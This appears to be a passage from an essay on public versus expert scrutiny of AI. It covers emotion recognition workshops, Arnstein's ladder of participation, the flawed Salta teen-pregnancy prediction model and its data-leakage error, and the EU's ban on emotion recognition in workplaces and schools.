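Participants noticed that the software did worse in dim light, and some thought their glasses confused it. Researchers already knew about both problems, but other discoveries would be harder to make in a laboratory. The software kept labeling one man's expression "disgust" when he felt none, and he began to wonder whether it meant that he was disgusted or disgusting. It labeled another man's ordinary face "suspicious". He had got into trouble at school without doing anything, he thought because he looked guilty to a teacher, and the idea of police seeing such a label scared him. An ordinary accuracy test would count a wrong "disgust"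 and a wrong "surprise" as equal mistakes, but the people being labeled don't experience them that way.

Some participants sided with the software. One woman whom it often labelled sad decided that this was "not really an error with the AI", because her resting face looks sad. Another began to doubt herself. Howell and colleagues take these reactions as a sign that the software could impose norms of expression on people. The reactions also show that participants could reach a conclusion the researchers did not share, which was much harder in Fake Smile.

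Howell and colleagues designed the study to invite scepticism, and they expected many errors because they had tried the software themselves. All the participants were under 40. The researchers treated people's own reports as the truth about their feelings, mainly for ethical reasons, while accepting that such reports have flaws. In a workplace study they cite, software agreed with employees' reports less than 60% of the time, but the researchers who ran that study noted that employees may forget an emotion or be unsure what they feel. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors in the reports rather than in the software.

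In 2025 Noura Howell and two doctoral students, Xingyu Li and Alexandra Teixeira Riggs, held workshops across Atlanta over about two months. Companies keep most emotion recognition systems secret, so Li and a colleague, Zhiming Dai, built one using a popular set of labelled faces and the most common design. In one demonstration it rated Li's expression as 82.35% surprise and 11.42% disgust. Participants tried the system, answered questions about it, and then drew the future they imagined for the technology or modelled it in clay, so they could propose ideas as well as react.

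Georgia Tech gives no attendance figures, and the researchers had not finished their analysis when it described the workshops in July 2025. Their early impressions resemble Emojify's results. Many participants rejected the idea that an expression alone reveals an emotion, and some pointed out that the "appropriate" expression varies with culture, age and setting. Li said of those who challenged the basic idea, "And they should." Li is probably right, but was endorsing their answer as the correct one. As with Emojify, this makes it somewhat hard to separate what participants found out from what the organisers already believed.

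### Participation without power

None of these projects gave participants a say over a system that anyone uses to judge people. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers remove or rename labels such as "disgust", or show them only at higher confidence levels, but Morphcast was not obliged to follow these suggestions.

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, described the general problem in a 1969 article, "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". She argued that participation without a redistribution of power leaves powerless people with an empty ritual. Her ladder has eight rungs, starting from the bottom:

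1. **Manipulation:** officials put people on committees with no power in order to win their support.
2. **Therapy:** officials treat people's attitudes as the problem and try to cure them.
3. **Informing:** officials tell people about plans and rights but offer no real way to reply.
4. **Consultation:** officials ask for opinions, often in surveys or public meetings, without any assurance that they will act on them.
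5. **Placation:** people can advise, but officials keep the right to decide.
6. **Partnership:** people and officials negotiate and share decisions.
7. **Delegated power:** people have the dominant say over a particular plan, or a veto.
8. **Citizen control:** people run the programme themselves.

Arnstein called informing, consultation and placation "tokenism". Emojify belongs somewhere between informing and consultation, as it told visitors about a technology and asked what they thought. Even this is slightly generous, because in Arnstein's scheme the decision-makers do the consulting, and the companies that sell emotion recognition never asked Emojify's visitors anything.

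It would be unfair to put Emojify on the bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder for steering visitors towards a conclusion. Arnstein had in mind officials who wanted backing for their own programmes, whereas Dovetail was a research group with no programme to run and no power to share. There is a stronger case for criticising the team's belief, as Nesta reports it, that Emojify is a good model for "meaningful democratic discussions of AI ethics". Democratic discussion normally has some route to a decision, and Nesta identifies no company or government that agreed to listen.

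Mona Sloane and colleagues raised a similar complaint in AI research in their 2020 paper "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning". They warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation points to public involvement to make a project look fair, or takes people's unpaid work, while the balance of power stays the same. They contrasted this with participation as justice, which depends on long-term relationships with communities. Emojify would not meet Gilman's definition of participation for Data & Society, which includes decision-making power.

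Emojify hardly exploited anyone, since its visitors gave up a few minutes and got a game in return. The warning about appearances matters more, because an emotion recognition company could build its own website, attract 40,000 visits and present them as public engagement. Judged by visits alone, the company's site would be as successful as Hagerty's.

The AIDS activists reached a higher rung of Arnstein's ladder than Emojify did, probably partnership, when they won seats on the committees of the federal trials programme. Hagerty's recent proposals on sign-language AI also aim higher than Emojify did, but they include both the authority to halt a purchase, which would be delegated power, and advice that officials can reject, which Arnstein called placation.

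## The case for expert scrutiny, and where the two views part

A person can favor leaving the scrutiny of AI to specialists without thinking the public is foolish. Some faults can be found only by someone who has the right training and can examine the data, the code or thousands of outputs. The people affected by AI usually have neither the training nor the access, just as an airline passenger has no way to find a crack in a turbine blade.

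An untrained panel could also hurt people by approving an unsafe system because the demonstration went well, or deny them a good system after hearing a frightening story. Nobody counts the people who would have benefited from a rejected system. Some tests also can't be open to everyone. For example, an evaluator who finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon should not publish the method.

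Leading AI companies already let some outside specialists in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. By late 2026, some of its staff were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had also brought in outside assessors.

No member of the public could do this work from outside. But the companies take part voluntarily and choose whom to let in, so it is a weaker check than a mandatory inspection.

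### Collins and Evans on "lay expertise"

Collins and Evans, who work in Hagerty's own field, raise a more awkward objection. They accept that the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew things the scientists did not, but deny that this shows anything about the public at large. In their view, the farmers were experts without certificates, and such people are "found in small specialist groups", not throughout the population. They refuse to use the phrase "lay expertise" because, they argue, if people who are not experts can have expertise, the word no longer distinguishes experts from anyone else.

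Collins and Evans complain that STS had shown that governments should consult more than a narrow circle of accredited scientists, but not how much wider the circle should be. They call this the Problem of Extension. Politicians can't wait for the answer, since they often have to choose whom to believe before the scientists agree.

Collins and Evans would choose participants by ability. Some people have "contributory" expertise, enough to add to the technical work itself, and others have "interactive" expertise, enough to hold a useful conversation with those who do it. The farmers could contribute to a study of sheep on contaminated hills, and the AIDS activists taught themselves to argue with virologists, but someone whom a program has scored once has neither kind of expertise.

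This limit applies to technical judgments, and everyone keeps their political rights. Collins and Evans concede that experts who issue verdicts in secret are usually the more urgent practical problem. In a later summary, they say their theory can be used against excessive reliance on science as well as unrestrained suspicion of experts.

Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, replied that courts, agencies and political customs determine who counts as an expert, and that they do so differently in different countries. She also thought Collins and Evans had mistaken the purpose of participation. In her view, citizens take part to challenge how officials have posed a question and to hold experts to account, which requires no special knowledge.

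Wynne (2008) listed Collins and Evans among several critics who had misunderstood his work. He asked whether such disputes are about knowledge and expertise at all, or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them. Officials who ask only "is it safe?" have already decided that the dispute is about knowledge and expertise.

Both replies are persuasive about who should choose the question, but they help less once people have chosen it. If everyone agrees to ask whether a model can predict pregnancy, someone still has to test the model, and a person who can't tell a sound test from a bad one won't be much help.

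### The pregnancy predictor in Salta

Hagerty, the activist Florencia Aranda and the journalist Diego Jemio researched a system that both specialists and activists examined. Microsoft and the Salta government presented the system in Buenos Aires on 20 March 2018, three weeks before the governor's television appearance.

The data came from a survey of poor districts in the city of Salta in 2016 and 2017. Interviewers visited homes, took photographs and recorded GPS positions. The reported number of residents covered ranges from 200,000 to almost 300,000. *What Artificial Intelligence is hiding* (Balmaceda, Pedace and Schleider, 2023) puts the number of girls and young women aged 10 to 19 at 12,692.

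The developers knew each one's age, ethnicity, country of origin, neighbourhood and any disability. They also knew how many people she lived with, whether the bathroom had hot water, whether the head of the household had dropped out of school, and whether she was or had been pregnant. Zuazo (2018) points out in *Algorithms and inequalities* that the developers had no data on contraception or sex education.

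When a girl was a minor, the interviewers obtained consent from the head of the household. Even that consent may not have been free, because families depended on the ministry behind the programme for vaccinations and free milk. Ana Pérez Declercq, who directs an observatory of violence against women, makes this point in *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022), a Wired article by Hagerty, Jemio and Aranda.

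#### What "86 per cent" meant

The governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, gave "86 per cent" as an individual girl's chance of a teenage pregnancy. The ministry's technology coordinator instead put the model's accuracy at close to 90%. According to Wired, the developers claimed 98.2%.

A girl's risk of pregnancy is different from a model's accuracy in predicting it. If one girl in ten becomes pregnant, a program that predicts "no" for every girl is 90% accurate but identifies none of the girls who become pregnant.

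The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) at the University of Buenos Aires found that the accuracy figure was unreliable too. Its researchers worked from a description of the method that a Microsoft developer had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The 2019 date for LIAA's report, *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies*, comes from a copy in an online database. Hagerty and colleagues date it to July 2018, but the Argentine newspaper El Cronista was already quoting the university's criticism in May of that year, within weeks of the broadcast.

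The developer had too few records of girls who had been pregnant, so he used a standard technique called SMOTE to add artificial ones, each a slight variation on real records. This is legitimate if the test records are set aside before the artificial ones are added. But he added the artificial records first, then split everything at random into training and test data, so a girl's record could end up in the training data while near-copies of it ended up in the test data.

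LIAA explains the effect by imagining a model that receives only the girls' names. The model could learn nothing useful about pregnancy from them, but if the test data contained near-copies of the same names, it could score very well by memorising which names went with a pregnancy. A combination of age, neighbourhood, ethnicity and household size works much like a name, because few girls share the same combination.

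As a hypothetical example, suppose the test has 1,000 records, and half are near-copies of training records. If the model gets all 500 near-copies right and 72% of the other 500, or 360, its reported accuracy is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. Its accuracy on girls whose records are new to it is only 72%. In the real case, LIAA concluded that the error made the system's true accuracy impossible to know.

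A programmer could correct the order of the steps in an afternoon, but the data had deeper faults. Families often hide teenage pregnancies or end them in secret, so LIAA suspected that the survey had recorded more of them in some parts of society than in others. Hagerty and colleagues say the report did not consider social context, which is a little unfair, since this objection depends on social context. LIAA also pointed out that a survey taken once can show, at best, who is or has been pregnant. To predict a pregnancy five or six years ahead, the developers needed information collected that long before the pregnancy.

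#### What the activists objected to

Feminist activists would also have opposed an accurate model. Argentina's Congress was debating whether to legalise abortion, and Peña and Varon (2019), in *Decolonising AI*, feared that conservatives would use the predictions to argue that a new law was unnecessary. They also objected that listing only girls in the database blamed them for pregnancies, as though no man were involved. Balmaceda and colleagues add that all pregnancies among young girls, and many among older teenagers, result from rape. In those cases, scoring the girl's risk draws attention away from the man who raped her.

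The activists' suspicions about motive had some basis. One of the programme's partners was the CONIN Foundation, a charity for malnourished children. Its founder, the doctor Abel Albino, campaigned against abortion, contraception and sex education in schools.

The province also did not explain how a list of names would prevent anything. Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda (2023), in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos*, cite an interview in which a journalist asked the official in charge whether the programme included sex education and contraceptives. He answered only that his team passed its results to the relevant departments.

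#### What became of it

The criticism did not stop the programme. Peña and Varon reported in 2019 that Salta was still using the platform and that it had spread to three other Argentine provinces and to La Guajira in Colombia. Wired wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether the programme had ended. Balmaceda and colleagues write that a new provincial government closed it and several other programmes after the 2019 elections, "not because of criticisms from activists".

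Their account is the most definite, though they cite no official explanation for the closure. A new government might also find it easier to drop a programme that had already attracted bad publicity. But nobody has produced evidence that either the activists or the computer scientists ended it.

### The European ban

The result was clearer in the European Union. For emotion recognition, the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 would mainly have required operators to tell people they were using it. In June the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban with narrow exceptions, such as some medical uses. That November more than 100 civil society organisations also demanded a ban.

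The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban the technology in workplaces, education, policing and border control. After negotiations with national governments, only the bans in workplaces and education survived, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

Those bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the Commission's guidelines, they protect job applicants as well as employees. They cover software that infers emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, but not from the wording of an email. A call centre may use such software on its customers but not on its staff. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most other emotion recognition, but it did not propose changing the bans.

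The Act gives two reasons for the ban. One is that the science is weak, as psychologists had established. The other is the imbalance of power between an employer and a worker, or a school and a pupil, which would remain even if the software worked perfectly.

Affected people took part in this, mostly through organisations. The European Disability Forum and PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants, helped draft the 2021 demand. Workers and students got their ban, but migrants at the border did not, even though their advocates had been involved from the start.

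### Who finds which harms

Finding the near-copies in the test data required knowing how a developer should test a model, which is good evidence for the expert-led view.

But the list of survey questions was enough to show that the province had asked about girls and not boys, and had not asked about contraception. Journalists reported both omissions. Balmaceda and colleagues note that parents could seldom answer such intimate questions about their daughters without prying or guessing. A mother in one of those districts could have described this weakness in the data, which LIAA could only suspect from Buenos Aires.

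LIAA also worked without special access. A developer had published his method, and someone else had already posted a very similar criticism on the same page. If AI companies published more, far more people could check their work than the few evaluators they give access to. Some information is too dangerous to publish, but that is no reason for a province to withhold how it tests a pregnancy model.

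### Who may decide whether a system should exist

Luciana Ferrer, one of the computer scientists who wrote the university's statement, told El Cronista that the work "was badly done" and that this was not a matter of opinion. She thought that careful researchers could do it better, that the code had to be public, and that it was hard to decide what to do with the results.

The activists did not want a better version of the model. If it had been right about every girl, the province would have had an accurate list of the names and addresses of poor teenagers it expected to become pregnant. Testing the model cannot settle whether a government should have such a list. Valeria Milanes, a digital rights lawyer, told the same newspaper that officials should first ask whether they need to automate a decision at all.

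Collins and Evans can accept this, because they leave political choices to everyone. The remaining disagreement is about where the technical part ends. If the public wants to ban models that can help build a weapon, it still needs specialists to test whether a given model can. That dispute is mostly about facts, so the specialists' answer may come close to settling it. The dispute in Salta was mostly about what a state may do to girls, and a specialist's opinion on that deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

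In Europe a parliament and national governments decided the corresponding question about emotion recognition, after hearing from specialists and campaigners.

### Who speaks for the affected public

The girls of Salta barely appear in the published accounts. Hagerty and colleagues quote a journalist who watched an official open one girl's file "at random" and display the pregnant 16-year-old's medical history, schooling and home life. Peña and Varon say that no affected community took part in developing the system.

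Activists spoke up instead, with reason, because families who relied on the ministry for milk could hardly risk criticising it. But the girls had not chosen the activists to speak for them, and Albino's foundation could also claim to speak for poor families. Its staff worked with those families, and Albino was widely respected for treating malnutrition.

A vote would not necessarily have helped the activists. Salta is among the most conservative and Catholic parts of Argentina, and its people might well have approved of the programme. To learn what the girls thought, somebody would have had to ask them in private, without making the milk depend on their answers, and some might have wanted the help.

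### Whether scrutiny changes decisions

The activists and journalists brought the system to national attention. Wired calls their work "a grassroots audit" and credits them with "effective resistance". But the platform still spread to other places, and the experts in this case had no more effect than the activists did. The ministry ignored the World Wide Web Foundation's recommendations, and the platform spread after LIAA had shown that its results were unsound.

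Public pressure did move the same governor on another issue that year. In May 2018, a ten-year-old girl in Salta who had been raped by her stepfather faced obstacles to getting an abortion, partly because of a restrictive 2012 provincial law. Urtubey repealed the law after a national outcry. The public could see what it had done to one child, and he could remove it with a single act. The pregnancy platform was harder to challenge because nobody outside the government knew what happened to a girl once she was on the list.

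In Europe, campaigners succeeded because a legislature was already writing a law and had the power to include what they asked for. Emojify's visitors had no such body to address, and neither did the speakers at a session on algorithms and inequality that Zuazo describes, held in Buenos Aires in mid-2018. The organisers had invited people from the private sector, but none came.
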